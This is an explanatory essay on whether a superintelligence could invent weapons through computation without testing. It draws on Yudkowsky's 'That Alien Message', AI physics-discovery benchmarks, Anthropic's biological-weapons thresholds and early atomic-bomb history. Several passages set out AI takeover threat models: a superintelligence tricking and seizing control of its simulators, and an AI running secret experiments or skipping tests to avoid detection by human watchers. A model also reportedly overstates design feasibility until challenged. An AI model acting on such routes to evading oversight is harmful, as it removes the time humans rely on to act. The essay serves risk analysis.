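# Whether a superintelligence could invent new weapons by simulation rather than experiment

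## What is claimed, and what would count as success

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a *superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Many people who worry about such a system expect it to acquire technology that humans lack, including new weapons. Some expect it to need very few experiments, because it could work out a design by thought and the device would work once built. Sceptics reply that any builder, however clever, has to test a new device, because they would fall well short of the data, precision or computing power needed to arrive at a working machine by calculation alone.

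The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, quotes her in its essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult any particular technology is to develop.

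A superintelligence would still obey physical law and have finite computing power, so it would not be omniscient. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) assumes that it has arbitrarily large computers, so any limit the paper establishes also applies to every less capable system.

### Three separate claims

The argument that a superintelligence could invent new weapons without experiments usually combines three claims, and accepting one of them is not a reason to accept the others.

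1. *Inference*: from little data, a superintelligence could work out laws of nature that nobody has told it.
2. *Computation*: from known laws, it could calculate what a device that nobody has built will do.
3. *First-attempt success*: the device would work as intended the first time someone built and used the whole of it.

Inference gets the most attention, partly because of a thought experiment in which a superintelligence recovers the law of gravity from a few video frames of a falling apple. The best-known defenders of the strong view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite Einstein, who reached general relativity from very few observations, in a page of the book's online supplement titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They add that careful thinkers could tell he was right before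 the eclipse photographs of 1919, because his theory already accounted for a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

The inference claim hardly matters for weapons, because any system that can read the internet can look up gravitation, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics, and physicists know of no ordinary machine that the published laws don't cover. Such a system needs only computation and first-attempt success. A more modest kind of inference is still important, which is the ability to find in old measurements a fact about a material or a living cell that everyone else has missed.

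Computation can fail even where the laws are complete, because applying them can take too much computing power. In 1926, Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons. Solving it exactly by brute force for a lump of ordinary material would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

First-attempt success comes apart from computation in both directions. A calculation may be right about the drawing and wrong about the object, because the workshop used a bad batch of metal or skipped a step that nobody had written down. And a builder who can calculate next to nothing may still succeed. Roman masons had no theory of stress, yet many of their bridges stand, since they used far more stone than the load required. (The ones that fell are no longer there to count.)

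### Predicting a bridge

*Simulation* means using a model to compute how a physical system will behave, without building the system. For example, an engineer can describe a new footbridge to a program, enter the loads from people and wind, and have the program calculate how far the bridge would bend.

In a *first-principles prediction*, the numbers in the model come from basic physical laws, without fitting to measurements of the thing predicted. The engineer would derive the strength of steel from the behaviour of electrons and atomic nuclei, without testing a steel bar. Bridge engineers instead rely on *calibration*, which is adjusting a model until it reproduces past measurements. These include laboratory tests in which many steel bars were pulled apart, and surveyors' timings of how finished bridges sway. A *full-scale test* is a trial of the complete device rather than its parts or materials.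 For the bridge, this would mean sending a crowd of volunteers across the finished deck before it opens to the public.

A calibrated simulation involves no new experiments, but it uses data from old ones. "Without experiment" can mean without new experiments or without any experimental data, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence depends on this ambiguity. Nobody proposes withholding the existing scientific record from a superintelligence, so the open question is how much more it would have to measure.

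*Model error* is a wrong prediction that arises because the model leaves out or misdescribes some effect. More computing on the same model does not fix it. On the day London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, the deck swayed sideways under the crowd. People on a swaying deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further. The designers had not allowed for that feedback, so a finer version of their simulation would not have predicted it. The bridge closed within days. Its engineers measured the effect with people walking on the deck, fitted dampers, and reopened the bridge in 2002.

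### How predictions fail

Heninger and Johnson list many sources of uncertainty, including limited instrument precision, theories applied outside the conditions in which they have been tested, outside forces, numerical error, and thermal and quantum noise. Most of the uncertainty about a planned device falls into four categories.

| What is wrong | On the footbridge | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | The steel that arrives is weaker than the drawings assume | Measuring this steel and this site |
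| Constants | The model has a swaying deck lose its energy too quickly | Calibration against existing bridges |
| A missing effect | The model treats walkers as a fixed load, and real walkers respond to the deck | Thinking of the effect, or a test that exposes it |
| Too little computing | The program divides the deck too coarsely to show a crack beginning at a weld | Faster machines and better algorithms |

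The critics dispute different rows. Heninger and Johnson start from chaos, behaviour in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. No instrument measures starting values perfectly, so detailed predictions of a chaotic system fail after a short time, no matter who makes them. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, argues that some processes have *computational irreducibility*, meaning that no method finds the outcome faster than running the process step by step. Another objection comes from computational physics. Physicists use shortcuts every day, but the ones fast enough to be practical give up accuracy, and the answer may then be too rough to design from.

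These are different arguments, and a reply to one may not answer the others. A larger computer can run more demanding simulations but does very little about chaos. Unlike a weather forecaster, a designer can choose a device that is easy to predict and build in a wide margin for whatever remains uncertain. That reply is good for bridges but weaker for weapons, which have to act on things their designer did not choose, such as the weather and human bodies.

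In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that even a civilisation of extremely fast thinkers must occasionally wait for an experimental result. They argue that the waiting would slow it down less than people suppose, because better thinking can often find the answer in existing data or replace a slow test with a quick one. The case of London's Millennium Bridge partly supports them. In 1993, seven years before it opened, engineers had published a study of a crowded Japanese footbridge that swayed in much the same way, but the model of the London bridge omitted the effect. A designer who had read everything could have included it, provided that they also recognised which of many thousands of published oddities applied to this deck. The engineers in London still relied on measurement to find out how strongly it applied.

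### What counts as working

Under the strictest standard, a superintelligence succeeds only if it makes no new measurements and the complete device works the first time. A looser standard allows tests of parts and materials and rules out only the full-scale test. The looser standard is more relevant to risk because small bench tests attract less notice than a trial of the whole weapon.

*Exploratory engineering* is looser still. It uses calculations from known physics to show that a future technology is possible before anyone can build it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch admits that it picked successful examples. Even a perfect record of such predictions would establish only that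 some workable design exists, which is much weaker than showing that a particular rocket will launch and reach its destination.

The degree of novelty also matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* reported that its AI model had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. According to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, the model worked from a short description of each device and a few brief prompts, and the circuit-board company Diode Computers assembled the boards. Diode has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, the prototypes have had no electrical validation or certification, and nobody independent has confirmed the performance figures. If the report is accurate, the designs still succeeded on the first attempt,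 which is a real advance, because over the previous year Diode had used earlier models to produce many boards that were 95 per cent complete but useless.

But the model chose its components from distributors' stock. Manufacturers had already tested those chips and published how they behave, so the physics most likely to produce surprises was settled before the design began. The result is good evidence that an AI system can combine known parts correctly, but little evidence about how it would do with a device whose parts nobody has made.

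A plan can be dangerous without being certain to succeed, so its probability of success matters. That probability falls as the plan relies on more untested devices. Suppose a plan needs five, each dependent on the one before and each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If the failures are independent, the whole plan has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, chance of working. With ten devices, the chance is about 35 per cent. A designer who can test and repair each stage before starting the next has a much better chance of success, which is much of the reason for testing.

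### Why the number of tests matters

If a superintelligence could compute everything, it could go from idea to weapon in little more time than it takes to build one. Every necessary experiment adds a delay that faster thought does not remove. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent travelling by horse. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

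In general, if a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and everything else speeds up by a factor *s*, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*f*. A weapons programme that spends a tenth of its time waiting on tests cannot run more than ten times faster, even if thinking takes no time at all. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that *f* is not fixed, because a clever enough mind would work on shrinking it. The formula leaves room for that, and the quarrel is then over how far *f* can fall.

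Experiments also need equipment, materials and people. An AI system running them in secret would have to buy or borrow a laboratory and persuade people to work in it, and someone might notice any of the purchases, recruits or failed prototypes. Watching for tests is therefore a useful defence that gives humans time to act, unless the system can develop a weapon without testing it, in which case there may be no visible sign of the weapon until it is used.

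### What present systems can do

Existing AI systems are not superintelligences, and their developers test for more modest abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

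In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's reasons are directly relevant to whether a design would work on the first attempt. Expert reviewers found that the model made order-of-magnitude errors of scale, gave figures that were guesses, and often overstated what a design could do. It revised its optimistic plans only when challenged, so users who knew enough to object caught its mistakes and others carried them forward. It rarely produced new ideas and tended to propose the same design whatever the prompt. When a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a novel agent with its help, the model contributed a good deal to the design, but raters found the plans only marginally feasible because the practical steps had large gaps.

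CB-2 tests whether a model can replace the specialist, not the laboratory. The work Anthropic has in mind explicitly includes verification and validation, so a model could cross the threshold even if the team using it still ran as many experiments as before.

Anthropic also judged that the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, falls short of CB-2. It is the same underlying model as the Fable 5.2 that designed the electronic prototypes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes its system card on two exercises with sixteen participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in one and fourteen in the other said that they could not have finished within the sixteen hours allowed without the model. Yet no report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but wants Anthropic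 to say what score would have changed it.

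## Inferring the laws of physics from three frames of video

The falling apple comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Yudkowsky that also makes an argument. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. People record each change as a binary digit. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 bits, which form a rectangular grid.

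Physicists and cryptographers study the grid for years and narrow the explanations to two. One is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects but look nothing like the next step of any favoured automaton. The third grid shows the objects accelerating, which requires a major revision of the theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

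The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings whose computer is probably simulating the humans' universe. The humans trick them and take over within three days of the senders' time. Yudkowsky means the humans to stand for a superintelligence and the senders for us. He argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank higher, but the superintelligence would be actively considering it.

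The story concedes more to experiment than its moral suggests. A planet full of geniuses could not choose between two theories with four million bits and ten years to think, and more data settled the matter almost at once. Later, before the humans build anything, they break into the senders' network and read their physics papers. Their engineering therefore rests on experiments that somebody else carried out. (The machines they then design work first time, but an author can simply decree that.)

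### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used data wastefully compared with *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of learning from data that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a string of bits. Before any data arrive, a program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so every extra bit of length halves the weight. The method then discards each program whose output contradicts the data, rescales the weights of the rest to add up to one, and uses those programs to predict the next bit.

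Simplicity matters a great deal under this rule. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is 100 bits longer, the longer one is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less probable. That ratio stays the same until an observation fits one program better than the other.

*That Alien Message* accepts that data set a limit on what anyone can deduce. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that programs holding a share *p* of the probability predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability *p* the bit is 1 and eliminates a share 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it is 0 and eliminates *p*. The expected loss is

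*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half. A surprising bit can eliminate far more, but surprising bits are rare.

By this measure, picking out a set of laws that takes 8,000 bits to write down needs about 8,000 useful bits. A single uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, holds more than seven million. Yudkowsky is right that people who hear of a limit tend to assume it is close to what humans already achieve. But as he says himself, a bit is useful only if it correlates with what you want to know, and you can't tell from the raw count how many of the seven million do.

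No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, either. It would have to determine, for every program, whether the program will ever produce its next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. A computer can approximate the weights by running many programs for a limited time, but it can't determine how far off the approximation is. Restricting the search to short programs hardly helps, since there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ strings of 8,000 bits. A superintelligence would also be a finite machine, so it would have to come up with promising hypotheses in some cleverer way, as physicists do, and we can't learn from the formalism how good at this it would be. Yudkowsky writes that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its data efficiently.

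### What the three frames contain

Many webcams take 30 frames a second. Call the apple's height in three successive frames *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃. Two frames would give only a speed, so three is the smallest number that can show acceleration. It appears in the second difference, *y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁, whose size is the acceleration of gravity times the square of the interval:

9.8 m/s² × (1/30 s)² ≈ 1.1 cm.

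If the picture is 1,000 pixels high and covers two metres, each pixel covers 2 mm and the second difference is about five pixels. A careful viewer could measure that, at least roughly.

At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by a fraction of order *GM/Rc*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. The fraction is about 7 parts in 10 billion. Applied to 1.1 cm, this correction shifts the apple by roughly a hundredth of a nanometre, which is about a tenth of the width of an atom and four billionths of a pixel. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help much, because a viewer who had not already measured the Earth's mass would attribute the difference to slightly stronger or weaker gravity.

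According to general relativity, physics works the same way in a small closed room on Earth as in one in an accelerating rocket. Only differences in gravity from place to place reveal that mass has curved space and time. Over a metre of height, gravity changes by 3 parts in 10 million. The webcam cannot detect that, so it cannot even show that gravity weakens with the square of distance, as Newton said.

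Newton's and Einstein's theories thus predict the same pixels, so the frames don't change the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that Einstein's theory takes 200 more bits to write as a program. A Solomonoff reasoner would then consider it about 10⁶⁰ times less probable than Newton's, both before the first frame and after the third. Einstein's theory is still under consideration, but so is every other computable theory, as they all were before the first frame.

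A finite superintelligence interested in mathematics might well come up with Einstein's equations while watching three frames of an apple, since Riemann had worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it. But the frames could not confirm that the equations are right, and anyone who wants to build a machine needs to know which theory to trust.

### The objections and the replies

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal posted a long reply on the forum LessWrong to the apple passage. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious, but many readers seem to have understood it the same way.

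According to titotal, a falling apple gives no sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, enough to move each by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The post gives a distance about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Two apples falling in a video would drop side by side without visibly approaching each other, and a viewer who knew nothing of the Earth would count that as evidence against attraction.

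A theory of attracting masses also has to assume an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A viewer could more simply suppose that the ground pulls everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Even if the viewer settled on attraction, they would have no reason to prefer an inverse-square law to an inverse-cube law. And because Newton's laws already explain everything a webcam can record, nothing would justify the extra complexity of general relativity. The evidence for general relativity came from a drift of about 40 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit and from the sun's bending of starlight by less than two arcseconds.

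The spaceship is an awkward example for a critic, though, because Einstein started from the same equivalence between gravity and acceleration in 1907. A mind that noticed it in the footage would have made a start, but it would lack Einstein's reason for going further. He already knew from a century of work on electricity and optics that nothing travels faster than light, which conflicted with Newton's theory that gravity acts instantly.

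titotal ends with a trick. The post invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and to look for a route to general relativity, then reveals that both came from computer animation and that the code behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that confidently deduced relativity from those two images would have been wrong.

Some commenters replied that the fall is the least informative part of the video, and that light, shadows and texture contain much more information. Coloured fringes at the edge of an object show that the lens bends different colours by different amounts, and the surface of an apple is evidence about chemistry. This is the stronger argument for Yudkowsky's claim, because a mind that worked out the full theory of light from the images would have the same reason Einstein had to doubt Newton. titotal doubts that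 the mind could learn much this way. For example, the spectrum of a glowing object depends on its temperature, and the mind has no idea what temperature is.

Other commenters pointed out that a full video holds megabits, while the laws may fit in a kilobyte. The reply was that laws alone do not produce a picture. A program that outputs the right pixels must also specify where the camera is, how its sensor works and what stands in front of it, which takes more bits. The number of extra bits need not be large. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes only about 270 bits if the program first simulates the whole universe, but no computer inside that universe could do that. A program that a real machine can run will instead draw an apple on an accelerating path, and such a program is compatible with almost any fundamental law.

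*LLM-IDEA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design experiments, distinguishes two reasons why an automated scientist may stop making progress. Either it is poor at proposing hypotheses or its data does not contain the answer. According to the paper, the best-known systems do not check which. The distinction is central to this dispute because greater intelligence solves the first problem, but the second requires a different observation.

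### Orbits without gravity

Some researchers have tested the inference claim on existing AI models, which are far weaker than a superintelligence but get far more data than three frames of video. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next in ten million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

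The team then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law. They gave it a few examples of the force on a planet, trained it briefly to predict the rest, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formula was nonsense, and when they repeated this on five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. In three of them, the force did not depend on distance. A much simpler method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, led to Newton's law every time.

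Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from early 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's path around its sun and ten values of the force, which was not named, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law but were unable to recognise it in a column of numbers. For weapons, recognising a relevant law matters more than rediscovering it, because a designer with access to all of published physics must still see which part applies. The trial was small, however, and newer models may well do better.

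Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give a partial explanation in a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*. They found that the original model had trouble representing space because it received positions as thousands of separate labels and had to learn which ones lay close together. They supplied ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. A model given 100 past positions then fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had done. When they limited it to the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly.

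The researchers limited the model to two past positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs two to predict a third. When the model could use more past positions, it predicted orbits more accurately, but without using forces. A fitted curve is good enough for an inventor if the new device stays within the range of the old data, but outside that range its predictions can be wrong without any sign of error.

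### Inventing laws to be found

A language model's training data includes text about Newton, so asking the model to rediscover his law proves little. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) instead uses altered versions of real laws, made for instance by changing an exponent. It has 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics, each hidden in three settings of increasing complexity, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses its own experiments, receives simulated results and submits a formula. It passes if the formula has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

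GPT-5, the best of the eleven models, found 75.9 per cent of the laws overall and 40.3 per cent in the hardest category. In that category, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 16.7 per cent and the others each found less than 6 per cent. These scores came from clean data. When Zheng and colleagues added random errors to the measurements at a level of just 0.0001, much less noise than a webcam produces, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini fell by 12 to 16 per cent.

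*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng et al., 2026) tested three newer but smaller models. The best, Muse-Glimmer-30B, found 66.5 per cent of the laws. Its score rose to 72.1 per cent when extra software made it keep a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. In the hardest category, its score rose from 12.5 to 16.7 per cent, still well below GPT-5's. The paper also sorted another small model's failures by cause. In about a quarter of them, the model had identified evidence that contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The comparison did not include the largest models of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about the current frontier.

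Changing an exponent in a law doesn't change which quantities matter, and finding those quantities is often the hard part of physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 22 simulated worlds with stranger rules, including invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that vary with time. A model places test particles, watches them move, then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes a world only if both are good. The strongest of eleven models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed where the cause was hidden. The falling apple is a problem of this kind, because almost all of the Earth's mass is outside the frame.

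Here too, the most accurate model was not the one that explained best. *EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap on problems from real research, such as the flow of ice shelves. The strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored much lower on scientific insight. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agents that had already written down a good law often failed to select it from their own candidates.

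### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on texts written up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is a fairer task than the apple because the texts would include special relativity, Riemann's geometry, the unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Loránd Eötvös's measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in 20 million. Success would show that a machine can find things in the existing record that almost everyone else has missed, a modest kind of inference that a weapons designer could use.

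Not all researchers at Google DeepMind expect success soon. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but have no mechanism for the leap to a new explanation. His main example is general relativity, because he thinks Einstein had too little data to have reached it by compressing observations into a shorter description, which is roughly what Solomonoff induction does. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same scarcity as evidence of how little data a great mind needs. Both readings understate what Einstein inherited. He made few observations of his own, but he started from Newton's law, which two centuries of astronomy supported.

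Existing period models are still too weak for the test. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, scored between 20 and 23 per cent on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash, an ordinary modern model, scored 98 per cent. A model that knows so little would fail to find general relativity because of its general weakness, so the result would reveal little.

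A stronger model would raise the opposite worry, that it had already seen the answer. Old books reach the training data through modern editions and catalogues, and a single modern preface could mention curved space. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to see whether they know of any after their cutoff. The models mostly passed, but the paper warns that this cannot rule out a leak, because a model that struggles to recall events from before its cutoff would also fail to recall later events it had read about.

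## The first atomic bombs and the Nth Country Experiment

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, the first of its kind ever exploded. Three days later it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, of a type tested on 16 July in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. The Los Alamos laboratory designed both bombs during the same two years, so the pair is unusually good evidence about when calculation can replace a full-scale test. The Hiroshima bomb is also the strongest historical example of a completely new kind of weapon that worked the first time.

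### Why one bomb needed a test and the other did not

Both bombs relied on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. In a small piece of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bomb has to keep its material in that harmless state until the moment of use and then change it very quickly.

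The uranium bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. The engineers of 1945 understood guns well, and they could study the parts one at a time. According to the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bombs), field tests with prototypes in late 1944 eased the remaining doubts about the gun. Los Alamos had also measured how neutrons behave in uranium and, in early 1945, had briefly run a chain reaction close to the explosive kind in the laboratory. The designers only had to calculate how these well-measured parts would act together.

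The plutonium bomb used *implosion*, in which explosives on all sides squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The squeeze has to be very even, and nobody had needed such precision from explosives before. The physicists could test parts of the arrangement separately, but whether the whole arrangement would squeeze evenly enough depended on all the parts working together.

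The Hiroshima bomb therefore meets the looser standard for first-attempt success but falls far short of the strict one, because its parts had been tested so many times. Its builders skipped the full test partly because they were confident it would work and partly because enriched uranium was so scarce. A test would have used up the material for the bomb itself and delayed a second one by about two months.

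In May 1945, the committee choosing targets for the atomic bombs planned for an explosion equal to 5,000 or 15,000 tons of TNT from the uranium bomb and at most 5,000 tons from the plutonium bomb. Historians now estimate that the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons.

### Guessing the yield of Trinity

The plutonium bomb was much harder to predict. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the wartime laboratory, describes a betting pool on the Trinity test's *yield*, the energy the explosion would release. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, reputedly chose 200 tons and then bet ten dollars that the bomb would not work. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, trusted his own part of the device. But he recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists'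 yield figures.

| Prediction or measurement | Tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Oppenheimer's guess | 200 |
| Kistiakowsky's guess | 1,000 |
| Laboratory's most probable yield, 10 July 1945 | 4,000 |
| Isidor Rabi's guess | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller's guess | about 45,000 |
| Official yield, 1945 | 18,600 |
| Official yield, revised 1963 | 21,000 |
| Reassessment, 2021 | 24,800 ± 2,000 |

Rabi won with 18,000 tons, which he had chosen only because he arrived late and the low numbers were all taken. The laboratory's best estimate was about a sixth of the latest figure for the yield. The yield also exceeded the range of 100 to 10,000 tons for which the scientists had planned their measurements.

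Later work also changed the measured yield of the Trinity test. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) describes how chemists at Los Alamos re-examined the glass that the explosion had made from desert sand. Some of the radioactive fragments of split plutonium had decayed into stable molybdenum, which raised the share of certain molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a per cent. From that excess, the chemists calculated how much plutonium had split. Their range for the yield excludes both earlier official figures.

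The physicists understood the principle of the bomb, and their device exploded on the first attempt, but they could not say in advance whether it would be weak or powerful enough to destroy a city. Just before the test, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, went through everything the laboratory knew and didn't know about the device. Frederick Reines, a physicist in the audience, remembered feeling afterwards as though they knew nothing.

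Before the Trinity test, 1,000 tons had been a reasonable guess for the yield of a plutonium bomb, but that single test changed the estimates. A week later, Oppenheimer wrote to the officers preparing the attacks that they could ignore the chance of a disappointing uranium bomb. He gave the first plutonium bomb to be used in war a 12 per cent chance of falling short of its best performance and a 2 per cent chance of yielding less than 1,000 tons, provided that no component failed.

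### The plutonium gun

Los Alamos originally expected to use a gun for plutonium as well as uranium, and not to need implosion. The plutonium gun bomb, called Thin Man, looked so simple that implosion got a low priority. Emilio Segrè tested the first small samples of plutonium, and the early measurements were encouraging. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1943 both theory and experiment indicated that a bomb of either metal would explode if the engineers could design it.

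Those samples came from a cyclotron, which makes plutonium in tiny amounts. The plutonium for a bomb had to come from a reactor, where it would be exposed to many more neutrons. Some plutonium-239 atoms would absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, which occasionally splits without being hit by anything. This *spontaneous fission* releases neutrons. If stray neutrons start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium are still coming together, the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted.

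The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor would contain more plutonium-240. In 1944, measurements of the first reactor plutonium, from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that he was right. *Thin Man (nuclear bomb)*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the earlier cyclotron samples had contained much less of this isotope, which seemed unavoidable in reactor plutonium. No gun that an aircraft could carry would be fast enough to prevent premature detonation. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and reorganised around implosion, which then seemed unlikely to work.

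The laboratory was similarly confident in two gun designs based on the same reasoning, but only one of them would have worked, because of a single property of one isotope.

Could anyone have obtained that number by thinking? Seaborg's warning shows that thought could go a long way. A physicist in 1943 could foresee that reactors would make plutonium-240 and that it might split spontaneously. The rate was another matter. A nucleus is held together by an energy barrier, and it splits spontaneously only when it *tunnels* through the barrier, a quantum process whose probability falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher or wider. In their theory of fission, published in 1939, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler estimated the average life of a uranium nucleus before it splits in this way. Their formula amounts to

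lifetime ≈ 10⁻²¹ seconds × *e*ᴳ,

where *G* grows with the width of the barrier and with the square root of its height. The rough values available to them made *G* about 116 and the lifetime about 10²² years. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Konstantin Petrzhak and Georgy Flerov detected the process and found a lifetime of between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ years. The estimate was wrong by a factor of at least 100,000, yet an error of only 10 to 12 per cent in *G* is enough to account for it.

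Bohr and Wheeler were among the best physicists alive, and their theory was essentially correct. A better theorist would have come closer, but predicting the fission rate to within a factor of two required knowing the fission barrier to within a fraction of a per cent. Modern computer calculations still often miss measured lifetimes by a factor of ten or more unless physicists fit them to data from similar nuclei. The designers also needed to know how readily plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting, which is just as hard to calculate.

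A smarter laboratory might still have lost less time by taking Seaborg's warning more seriously and putting more people on implosion in 1943, so that the alternative was further along when the bad news came. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly claim this as support, since better thinking would have shortened the delay, but the laboratory would still have needed a reactor and a sample.

A designer today can look the rate up in a table. The difficulty returns for any weapon that depends on a property nobody has measured, and the plutonium gun is a warning that such a property can be hard to spot. Los Alamos had measured plutonium, after all, and had simply not yet been able to measure the plutonium it was going to use. (Plutonium also takes several different solid forms, which caused the metallurgists separate trouble.)

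### Three physicists and a library

Twenty years later the Livermore laboratory in California, the second American centre for weapons design, tested whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets could design a working bomb from published knowledge. Officials at the time used the term "Nth country" for whichever state would be next to build nuclear weapons.

The Nth Country Experiment began in May 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who both had new doctorates and worked half-time. Robert Selden, a young physicist serving in the army, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) records that Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and that Selden, whose doctorate was on liquid helium, knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. At his job interview, Selden tried hard to recall something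 about nuclear physics and found it odd that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

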